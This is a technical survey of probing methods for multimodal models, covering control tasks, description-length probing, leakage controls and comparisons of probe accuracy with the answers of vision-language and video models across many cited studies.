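Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave each occurrence of the word that same tag. A probe can get these tags right in new sentences only by recognising the word and recalling its tag. The comparison between the two tasks is

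selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a siren dataset mixes 200 source recordings into thousands of clips. A researcher trains a probe on the real labels, then gives each recording a random label and trains the same probe on those. If the probe scores 88 per cent on the real labels and 62 per cent on the random ones, its selectivity is 26 points. A larger probe that scores 90 and 84 has a selectivity of only 6, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. The 62 per cent measures how well the probe could do by memorising, not how much of the 88 per cent came from memorising.

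In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a gap they call selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, which cut selectivity from 26.0 to 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. ELMo's first layer looked better on accuracy (97.2 to 96.6), but its second looked better on selectivity (31.4 to 26.0).

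Control tasks are harder to build for images and sound than for words, because they need a unit that recurs between the training and test sets, and most clips don't. If a researcher shuffles labels over unrelated clips, any probe will score about chance on new clips, however many weights it has, so selectivity reduces to accuracy minus chance. Belinkov notes a similar difficulty with properties of whole sentences. The researcher has to pick a recurring unit that the probe might recognise, such as the source recording, the speaker or the position in the sequence.

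*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes with real labels beat those with shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position. The same two controls would suit probes on video frames.

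Control tasks may be a poor match for the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best solution to the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the other tests pointed the opposite way. Activations encode which word is present, so a good score on random tags is not entirely due to the probe. Selectivity is most useful for comparing similar probes on the same data. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, has a section on them.

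### How hard the labels are to learn

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of the effort needed to reach it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations x, but only Alice has the labels y, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, she can use it to send that label in −log₂ p bits. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe it.

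Their simpler method, the online code, handles this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K classes and t(1) labels in the first block, the total is

L = t(1) log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

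where the sum runs over all later labels. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, sending everything uncompressed takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the first 100 labels cost 1 bit each, the next 100 cost 0.6, the next 200 cost 0.4 and the last 600 cost 0.3. The total is 100 + 60 + 80 + 180 = 420 bits. A pattern that the probe picks up from a few examples gives a short code, while one that it has to memorise case by case gives a long one.

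A probe on ELMo's embedding layer was 96.3 per cent accurate on random tags and 93.7 per cent accurate on real ones. But the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings at that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags eight times, while description length was never shorter for them.

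Multimodal datasets are often too small for this exact procedure. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1 per cent of about 950,000 labelled words, but 0.1 per cent of a 710-image set is less than one image. The blocks have to be larger, and the result will depend more on which images come first, so it makes sense to average over several random orders.

### What an untrained network would give

Any network, trained or not, preserves some of the structure in its input. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Part-of-speech probes scored 91.3 per cent on the embeddings alone, 95.7 on the random network and 97.8 on the trained one. Mixing neighbouring words together in untrained layers therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the trained network's gain over the embeddings. The corresponding code lengths were 462, 294 and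 192 kilobits.

In a vision-language model, randomising only the language model tests what its training added. Randomising the image encoder as well tests what the architecture can extract from pixels. For a claim about the language model, keeping the trained encoder gives the stricter baseline, because the baseline then includes whatever the encoder supplies. The trained and randomised networks need to be probed at the same layer with the same pooling. Their activations also need to be standardised, because random weights can produce vectors of a very different size.

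### Leakage through words

If the question "Where is the siren coming from?" appears only with clips that contain sirens, a probe can predict the label from the question alone. A text-only baseline measures this by training a classifier on just the words, with the same training and test split as the probe.

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) probed omnimodal models for whether a question about a film clip contained a false detail, such as a blue shirt where the clip showed a maroon one. A language model wrote the questions, and a classifier using only word counts identified the false visual details 73.4 per cent of the time without access to the clips, so 50 per cent would have been the wrong baseline. The researchers also tried sentence embeddings. Running the omnimodal model on the question alone and probing the same layer is a stronger control because it can catch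 regularities that word counts miss.

Subtracting the text score from the probe score does not isolate what the model saw or heard, because the two classifiers may succeed on the same examples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also removed text-predictable features from the activations before probing. In its simplest form, this fits a regression from text features t to activations h on the training examples, then subtracts the prediction:

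h′ = h − (At + c)

The probe receives only h′. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to remove information about speech sounds, and warns that a linear fit can leave some of the unwanted information behind or remove too much. For example, if questions about ambulances usually accompany clips with sirens, subtracting the text information will also remove some of the audio information. A fall in accuracy after removal is therefore ambiguous, while accuracy that stays high is stronger evidence, provided the text features were rich enough.

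### Leakage through the other modality

Sirens and visible ambulances tend to occur together, so a probe trained to detect sirens may be relying on the video. Restricting the probe to audio tokens does not rule this out if the video comes first in the input, because the audio tokens can attend to the frames.

The control is to swap the soundtrack while keeping the video and the question the same. A researcher can train the probe on ordinary clips and test it on all four combinations of visible or absent ambulance and audible or absent siren. If it detects 90 per cent of sirens when an ambulance is in view but only 55 per cent when none is, much of the score came from the picture. The researcher should report the four results separately, because an average would hide the difference. Similarly, shuffling a video's frames tests whether the probe relies on their order.

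The choice of replacement image affects the result. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a test on PaliGemma 2 that held the text fixed and changed the image. Features that respond to writing in images lost 16.6 per cent of their mean activation with another image from the same dataset, 28.7 per cent with random noise and 36.8 per cent with plain grey. Spatial features lost 7.2, 13.2 and 8.3 per cent respectively. A random image from the dataset often has some of the property being tested, which makes the test too mild, so it is better to pick an image known to lack that property. Grey and noise remove the property completely, but part of the change may come from how unlike ordinary photographs they are.

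### Scene shortcuts and the construction-hazard study

Swapping a whole image changes too much when the property under study is a relation within the scene. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in that property. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, built 355 such pairs to find out why vision-language models raise false alarms about workers near excavators. The models may fail to detect the worker or the machine, fail to encode the distance between them, or encode it and still answer "hazard" because the two appear together.

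Zhou digitally removed all the workers from construction photographs, then made two versions of each photograph, one with a worker pasted back near the excavator and one with the worker far from it. Zhou averaged the activations over all tokens at a layer and trained a logistic probe to tell near from far. Both versions have the same background, worker's appearance and prompt. The worker stays at about the same height in the frame, so height is a poor clue to distance. Every image contains one worker and one excavator, so detecting either object cannot help the probe.

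The probe was tested in five folds of 71 pairs, with both images of a pair always in the same fold. If several clips from one recording share a label, splitting them between training and test inflates the score, because the probe can predict the label from features of the recording. The images in a near/far pair have opposite labels, so if they were split, features of the shared scene would push the probe towards the wrong answer. In both cases, the score would no longer measure how well the probe handles new scenes.

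The table compares the probe with the models' own answers. The AUC for the answers uses the relative probability of "HAZARD" and "SAFE", and balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on near and far images.

| Model | AUC, answer | AUC, probe | Balanced accuracy, answer | Balanced accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.681 | 0.824 | 0.552 | 0.746 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.633 | 0.913 | 0.500 | 0.831 |

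InternVL3.5 labelled all 710 images "HAZARD", yet a probe could usually distinguish near from far. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 76.1 per cent of the far images hazardous, but only 11.0 per cent of the same scenes without a worker. Its false alarms therefore depended mostly on the worker's presence.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had 568 labelled images to learn this one distinction, while the models had only a prompt. Part of the gap in balanced accuracy also comes from the model's threshold for choosing between the two answers. With the best possible threshold, Qwen2.5-VL would have scored 0.648 in a run at reduced image resolution, still well below the probe. Zhou also chose the layer that scored best on these same images, which makes the result slightly optimistic.

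A more serious limit is that the Qwen2.5-VL probe's AUC fell to 0.521, barely above chance, on 140 unedited photographs. Probes for the presence of a worker or an excavator still worked. Grouped folds prevent a probe from relying on memorised scenes, but not from relying on cues that all the edited scenes share. For example, Zhou's first method placed the far worker as far from the machine as the rules allowed, so position in the frame may have helped to separate the classes. The pairs show that the models' activations distinguish near from far in these edited images, but not that the models have a general representation of danger or distance.

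The right way to group examples when splitting them into training and test sets depends on the claim. A probe for speaker identity needs the same speakers in both sets, but in different recordings. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, wanted to predict when Qwen2-Audio would invent an answer that the recording did not contain. They grouped questions by passage because questions about the same passage share audio. They trained and tested only on unanswerable questions, since a probe on a mixed set could score well just by recognising which questions had answers. Their best AUC was 0.773, with an interval from 0.671 to 0.863. It was the highest from sixteen combinations of layer and pooling, on a set with only 25 negative examples, so a new sample would probably give a lower figure.

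### The same probe for every model, or the best one for each

A probe may suit one model better than another, which complicates comparisons between models. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) used the same attentive probe for every video encoder, with two layers, eight attention heads and about 15.9 million parameters, so that no encoder would benefit from a larger or better-matched probe. The encoders were also similar in size. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on undamaged clips from two action-recognition datasets, Something-Something v2 (SSv2) and EGTEA Gaze+ (EGTEA), and results from simpler readouts on 21 EGTEA classes.

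| Encoder | Attentive, SSv2 | Attentive, EGTEA | Linear, 21 classes | Nearest neighbour, 21 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 71.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 73.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 70.1 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 66.6 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.8 | 59.3 | 79.2 | 70.4 |
| VideoPrism | 29.9 | 41.5 | 66.8 | 50.4 |

V-JEPA 2.1 comes first and VideoPrism last in every column, but the order of the models between them depends on the probe. On the same 21 classes, V-JEPA 2 beats VideoMAEv2 with a linear probe and loses to it with nearest neighbours. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) reports a smaller change in ranking among audio-visual models. Its model led all six comparisons with an attentive probe but lost one of them, 22.2 to 22.6, with a linear probe.

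Even with an identical probe, other differences can affect a comparison between encoders. On EGTEA, the probes for V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 were still improving when they reached the training limit, while the probe for VideoMAEv2 had stopped improving. Alrasheed and colleagues also kept the image resolution and clip length each encoder was released with, and they acknowledge that these differences prevent a clean test of the training method.

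A fixed probe measures how accessible the information is to that particular probe. It is the right choice for someone who plans to attach the same small network to whichever encoder scores best. A claim that one model contains less information than another needs a wider search, because the lower score may come from a poor match between probe and model. Belinkov describes an argument for using the most complex probe in that case, and a proposal to report accuracy over a range of complexities. A fair search tries the same layers, probe sizes and regularisation strengths for every model, and chooses among them on validation data that is not used in the final test.

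### Predicting activations from known features

Even a well-controlled probe does not show how prominent a property is in the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed the speech model wav2vec2 and recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. These figures cannot be compared because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

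Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction. Their encoding probe is a regression that predicts the activations from known features: acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker, syntax and word meaning. They score it by the share of variance it fails to explain,

U = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

and then refit it without one group of features. The contribution of that group is

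U(without the group) − U(all features)

This puts all the groups on a common scale and counts only what each adds to the others. In the standard model, acoustic measurements and speech sounds each contributed more than speaker identity, although speaker identity was easier to decode. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, speech sounds could still be decoded from the top layers but contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers.

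The two results are compatible. Suppose an activation has 1,000 independent features of equal variance, and the siren label exactly determines one of them. A decoding probe can then detect sirens perfectly, even though the label explains only 0.1 per cent of the activation's variance in an encoding probe.

The size of a feature group affects its contribution. Shen and colleagues represented word meaning with 100 numbers. When they compressed these to 25, the size of the acoustic group, word meaning kept only about 57 per cent of its contribution. They consider comparisons of one group across models more reliable than comparisons between groups. To check the method, they shuffled a group's values instead of deleting them, which keeps the number of inputs constant, and got nearly the same results.

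An encoding probe also tests only the features the researcher thought to include, and it is as correlational as a decoding probe. A model's output can depend on a small component of the representation and not on a large one, so the variance a feature explains does not measure how much the model uses it. In vision-language models, a few sink tokens could also dominate the total variance, so studies of these models should report results with and without them.

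## Trained probes on images

Most probing studies of vision-language models try to find where visual information is lost between the pixels and the answer. Researchers train a separate copy of the same probe at the encoder's output, after the connector and in the language model. They also ask the model the same question in words, usually listing the possible answers in the prompt, and check the reply against the label. If the probes score above 90 per cent and the answers score 30 per cent, researchers usually conclude that the encoder supplied the information and the language model failed to use it.

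Several studies from 2024 to 2026 reach this conclusion. Most have the same weakness as Zhou's study of construction photographs, because they trained the probe on labelled examples but gave the model only a question.

### Circles and crossing lines

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial models on seven simple visual tasks, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 77.8 per cent accuracy. To locate the source of the errors, they probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-vision with 4.2 billion. They averaged each image's patch vectors and trained a logistic-regression probe on the averages from 8,880 pictures of circles or 4,410 pictures of lines.

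The probes scored at least 99.47 per cent before the connector and at least 99.58 per cent after it. When asked about the lines, the two models scored 33.1 and 37.8 per cent, where guessing gives 33.3. On the circles they scored 73.2 and 83.6 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The models date from 2024, and their answer scores don't indicate how well current models would do.

A probe trained only on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped was also perfect on wider gaps and larger overlaps, while one trained on those easier cases did poorly on the close ones. The encoder's features contain the fine distinction, but a probe learns to use it only if its training examples can't be classified without it.

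### Objects, counts and positions

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the design to more ordinary tasks and a wider range of models. They trained linear probes on averaged vectors from the encoder, the connector and the language model's output tokens. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, in per cent.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Output probe | Answer | Chance |
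|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 6.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 6.6 |
| Counting, 1 to 4 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25 |

The connector loses little information, but accuracy drops sharply between the connector and the answer, mainly for fine distinctions such as dog breeds. A bigger language model helps somewhat. In LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 31.0 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 49.4 per cent with 34 billion, still well below the 86.9 per cent scored by a probe on the larger version's connector. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since only 0.17 per cent of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 were about dog breeds.

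They also trained the LLaVA-NeXT probes on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to about chance, at 4.7 to 6.1 per cent for dog breeds and 22.5 to 25.4 per cent for positions. Shuffling labels over unrelated images almost guarantees this result, so the control adds little.

The output probe may do little more than recover the model's reply, because the output tokens are the positions where the model produces it. In counting, the probe's score equals the answer score to the decimal. The probe does not measure what the image tokens inside the language model contain, so its poor score is weaker evidence against the language model than it appears, even though it had the same training as the other two probes.

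The last row of the table reverses the pattern. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about spatial arrangement, and they note that only 0.2 per cent of the captions in one large training set for such encoders describe it. This is the most direct claim in this group of studies that the encoder lacks information, but their own results count against it. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63.0 per cent of the position questions correctly, and its 13-billion-parameter version answered 74.0 per cent. A text-only language model scored 25.6 per cent on the same questions, so the text alone was not enough to answer them this well. The information must have come through the encoder, because LLaVA's language model has no other access to the picture.

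The probe probably failed because averaging the patch vectors discards most of the layout and the encoder never receives the question. If a dog is to the left of a cat, the correct answer is "left" when the question is about the dog and "right" when it is about the cat. A probe that could tell side-by-side pairs from stacked ones, but not which object the question was about, would score 50 per cent. All the encoders scored between 47.0 and 50.5 per cent.

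A language model can also do some of the visual processing itself. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports experiments that switched off parts of self-attention in three models with CLIP encoders. When the image vectors contained less context from the rest of the picture, the language model largely compensated. The whole model can therefore perform better than a linear probe on the encoder would suggest.

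### Taking the training away from the probe

A trained probe has learned from labels, can output only valid answers, and doesn't have to interpret a question. These advantages may explain part of the gap between its score and the model's. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by using a readout that needs no training or by giving the model labelled examples too.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) took the first route. It used four models with the same language model but different encoders, and the developers had kept the encoders' weights frozen while training the connector. Any difference between an encoder's results and its model's answers therefore arose after the encoder. In three of the six tasks, the model must choose which of four points in a second picture matches a marked point in the first. The readout for these tasks picks the candidate whose encoder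 vector has the highest cosine similarity to the vector at the marked point. To find the odd one out among pictures of objects, it picks the image least similar to the others. For art style, it multiplies the matrix of patch vectors by its own transpose, which keeps texture and discards layout, and picks the closer match. Only the depth task needed a trained readout, and its training images came from a separate dataset.

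The table shows results in per cent for DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. The last column gives the score when the model received a blank image.

| Task | Encoder readout | Answer | Answer, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match the same part of an object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
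| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Training on the task's labels cannot explain most of these gaps. The readout still had some help, because the researchers chose a suitable method for each task and gave the readout the coordinates of the points, while the model had to find the markers, read their letters and work out what to compare in pictures stitched into one image. Stitching is not the whole problem. Fu and colleagues also tested models that accept several images on the odd-one-out task, where chance is 32.5 per cent. The best, Qwen-VL, scored 43.0 per cent, and 45.2 per cent with one worked example in the prompt.

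Readout quality also varied by encoder. With SigLIP, an encoder trained on captions, the readout scored 24.8 per cent at matching parts with the same function, which is no better than guessing. DINOv2 had the best readout in five of the six tasks, but the model built on it did not give the best answers in any task. Ranking encoders by their models' answers can therefore be misleading.

For four of the tasks, Fu and colleagues repeated the readout after the connector and through the layers of the language model. The readout mostly still worked, though its performance dropped sharply in the final layer on some tasks. Those drops cannot explain the wrong answers. Attention in each transformer layer uses the previous layer's output, so the final layer's output at an image position does not affect any other token.

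*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) provides a different kind of evidence that models under-use what they encode. Liu et al. used attention in the model's deeper layers to find the relevant parts of an image, then masked the rest. This raised accuracy without any training in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Because the method compares two sets of answers from the same model, it avoids the mismatch between a probe and a prompt.

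### Giving the model examples too

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues put two worked examples of the circle task in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 91.7 to 77.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 72.7 to 68.0 per cent for GPT-4o. The probe had 8,880 examples, so adding two to the prompt does little to make the comparison equal.

Fu and colleagues first trained one to ten extra vectors at the start of the prompt, using 1,000 examples per task, but this barely improved performance. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, training 16.7 million parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks and increased the model's attention to the marked points.

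Part of the gain came from correcting a preference for certain answer letters. Fu and colleagues measured this preference by the total variation distance between the model's answers and the correct ones,

TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

where p(k) is the share of the model's answers that were option k and q(k) is the share of questions for which k was right. On matching points in a scene, the distance was 0.494 before fine-tuning. It was 0.121 after fine-tuning the language model, 0.364 after the connector and 0.500 after the encoder. Equal numbers of parameters do not make this a perfectly even contest, since changes to the language model can correct a bias towards the letter A directly. The result does show that the language model can learn to use the encoder's features without any change to the encoder.

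Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned another model, Bunny, on up to 100,000 pictures of circles. Its accuracy started at 17.1 per cent when judging whether circles overlapped and 11.7 per cent when judging whether they touched, and rose to at most 36.8 per cent. These are yes-or-no questions, so scores that far below 50 per cent suggest that many replies were not valid answers. One version produced only an end-of-text token. The experiment is better evidence that the training failed than that the language model cannot use its visual input.

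### Slant from texture

The most informative test of fine-tuning comes from Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*. Their pictures show two flat surfaces that meet in a fold, like an open greeting card, and the only clue to their slant is how the polka dots on them shrink and flatten. The pictures vary in field of view F, in whether the fold points towards the viewer (convex) or away (concave), and in optical slant σ, which corresponds directly to the change in the dots. The models have to estimate physical slant ρ, the angle between each surface and a plane facing the viewer:

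ρ = σ − F/4 for a convex fold, and ρ = σ + F/4 for a concave one

The answer should carry a minus sign if the fold is concave.

The team averaged the 64 image tokens that Qwen2.5-VL-3B passes to its language model and fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α|w|²

with α = 1. On new images, R² was 0.988 for optical slant, 0.884 for field of view and 0.828 for physical slant. A probe for convex against concave was 96 per cent accurate. The model's own answers used only three different values for 400 test images, with an average error of 48.3 degrees, and they distinguished convex from concave no better than chance.

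The figure of 0.988 is for optical slant, which no one asked the model to estimate. Optical slant is also easy to read from texture, since R² was already 0.992 after the first block of the encoder. The 0.828 for physical slant is a fairer figure, but most of the variation in physical slant comes from its sign. Given the study's range of slants and fields of view, using only the average slant for each kind of fold (34 degrees for convex, −51 for concave) as the prediction would give an R² of about 0.93 and an average error of about 10 degrees. The probe's error was 14.5 degrees on Qwen2.5-VL, 10.2 on LLaVA-1.5 and 10.5 on PaliGemma. The probes for physical slant are therefore weak evidence that the image tokens encode it as a graded quantity.

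Fine-tuning provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained some of Qwen2.5-VL's attention weights on labelled pictures from the same set. The average error fell to 18.9 degrees after 3 passes through the data, 5.6 after 10 and 4.7 after 100, far below the probe's. Accuracy at telling convex from concave rose from 50 to 96.8 per cent. So the model can express slant in words once it is trained on labelled pictures, as the probe was. Its original failure reflects how it had learned to use its visual input, not a fixed limit of the language model.

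After fine-tuning, there were 171 different answers for the 200 different true slants in the test set. Little of the clustering at preferred values therefore remained, although Zhang and colleagues emphasise that it persists. Four labelled examples in the prompt did not help, and errors stayed above 40 degrees. Twelve further models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also did badly without fine-tuning, with an R² of at most 0.16. Poor answers are thus not confined to small or open models, although no one can probe the closed ones to see what they encode.

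The team also probed Chameleon, a model that processes image and text tokens in the same layers. Their probes decoded physical slant with an R² above 0.9 in much of the network, but R² fell to 0.065 in the last layer. They interpret this drop as the language-generation step discarding the geometry. But as in the study by Fu and colleagues, no other token's computation uses the last layer's output at the image positions, so a loss there cannot affect the answer.

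### From probes to interventions on LLaVA-NeXT

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used probes and then interventions to find out what information the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT already uses, rather than what it can learn to use through fine-tuning. They first averaged the image tokens at a given layer of the language model and trained a linear probe to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Probes throughout the model did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the features of strong image encoders.

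For the intervention, they chose 50 random pairs of classes, such as hay and pizza, and computed a steering vector for each pair:

v = (mean activation for the target class) − (mean activation for the original class)

The team added a multiple of the vector v to every image token at one layer and asked the model about the picture. A second language model rated each reply for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target class, and its ratings agreed well with those of human judges. The steering moved replies towards the target class while preserving other facts about the scene. For example, when the team steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards pizza, the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting. The experiment shows that class information in the image tokens affects the output, but it does not test the trained probes' own directions, because the steering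 vectors are differences between averages rather than the probes' weights.

Steering worked best in the early and middle layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the replies, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to their coherence. They conclude that by then the model has moved the image information into the text tokens. Coherence is a loose measure, though, because a fluent description of the wrong picture would also score well. If they are right, an accurate probe on the image tokens at a late layer, such as layer 25, would show that the information is still there, but not that the model still uses it.

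The team also tried to steer with two sets of vectors derived from text, one from the output layer's vectors for the class names and the other from the activations produced when the model reads those names. Neither set steered the image tokens any better than random vectors. At the image tokens, the model does not seem to represent a pizza in an image the same way it represents the word "pizza".

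ImageNet classes cover only the concepts that somebody has labelled. To look for others, Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f(k). The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most of the feature values f(k) at zero. They trained one autoencoder at each of five layers on a mixture of image and text tokens. Each had about 32,000 features, of which around five were active for a typical token. Replacing the image tokens with their reconstructions only slightly reduced the model's benchmark scores. Replacing all tokens reduced the scores almost to chance, perhaps because the training text was mostly captions and simple instructions.

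The autoencoders had no class labels, yet combining only 20 features reproduced most of a steering vector's effect. Most features responded to only images or only text, but the share that responded to both grew in deeper layers.

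## Trained probes on video

Probing video raises the same problems as probing images and adds the problem of time, but many video labels have little to do with time. For example, one frame of a person in a pool is usually enough to predict the label "swimming". A probe that predicts this label from video activations may detect only information that an image encoder would also capture.

In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) tested how far this applies to TempCompass, a benchmark meant to measure understanding of time. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, given only the first frame, all frames in random order, or the normal clip.

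| Question about | First frame | Shuffled frames | Full clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 93.2 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Speed | 42.3 | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| Direction | 34.9 | 39.7 | 50.4 |
| Order of events | 58.3 | 49.6 | 76.8 |
| Change in an attribute | 28.8 | 43.4 | 78.1 |

Probes answer action questions almost as well from one frame as from several. They answer speed questions better from several frames, but having the frames in the correct order barely helps. On questions about the order of events, probes do better with the first frame than with a shuffled clip because the first frame shows which event came first, so a middle frame is a better single-frame baseline.

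Synthetic data can have similar shortcuts. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of clips that speed up being shorter than clips that slow down, or ending in a different place. A probe could then separate the two classes without using motion.

### What averaging removes

Suppose an encoder processes each frame separately and outputs two numbers, the amount of water in a jug and the amount in a glass. A three-frame clip of someone pouring gives

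h(1) = (4, 0), h(2) = (2, 2), h(3) = (0, 4)

The same clip played backwards gives these vectors in the opposite order. In both cases the mean is

⅓ (4 + 2 + 0, 0 + 2 + 4) = (2, 2)

A probe on the mean receives the same input for both clips, so it gives the same answer however many layers it has. Taking the largest value of each feature also fails, since it gives (4, 4) for both clips. So does attention pooling if its weights depend only on each frame's content. Luan and colleagues prove the general result that no predictor that ignores order can be expected to beat 50 per cent on a balanced set of clips and their reversals, because a clip and its reversal contain the same unordered set of frames.

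One solution is to join the frame vectors end to end, which gives (4, 0, 2, 2, 0, 4) for the forward clip and (0, 4, 2, 2, 4, 0) for the reversed one. A linear probe that subtracts the fifth number from the first then outputs 4 for the forward clip and −4 for the reversed one. But the encoder supplied only the contents of each frame, and the researcher added the order by giving each frame a fixed place in the vector.

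The encoder can also combine information across frames before the averaging. Suppose it adds a third number to each frame's vector for how much the glass has filled since the previous frame. The forward clip gives 0, 2 and 2, and the reversed clip gives 0, −2 and −2, so the means are 4/3 and −4/3. Averaging therefore removes information about frame order only if the encoder has not already put it into the individual vectors.

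### Physically possible and impossible events

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) is the broadest comparison of probes on video encoders. It tests whether the frozen activations of three model families distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a clip, VideoMAE learns by reconstructing the hidden pixels, and LTX-Video generates video by removing noise step by step.

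The team used two datasets with strict scoring. IntPhys2 has 253 scenes, each with two possible and two impossible clips, which test principles such as objects not vanishing or passing through each other. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this condition one time in six. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) has pairs of similar clips with opposite answers. The team kept 4,943 pairs about physical plausibility and counted a pair as correct only if the probe classified both clips correctly. Guessing independently on each clip would get 25 per cent of pairs right, while a probe that always gives both clips the same answer would score zero.

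The team trained separate probes at about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model and at the end. The linear probe and the MLP probe, a small network with hidden layers, both used the mean of all tokens. The temporal attentive probe combined information across the individual tokens with one self-attention layer, then pooled them with another attention layer. The table gives the average over three training runs, in per cent, for the largest version of each model at its best depth.

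| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
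| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

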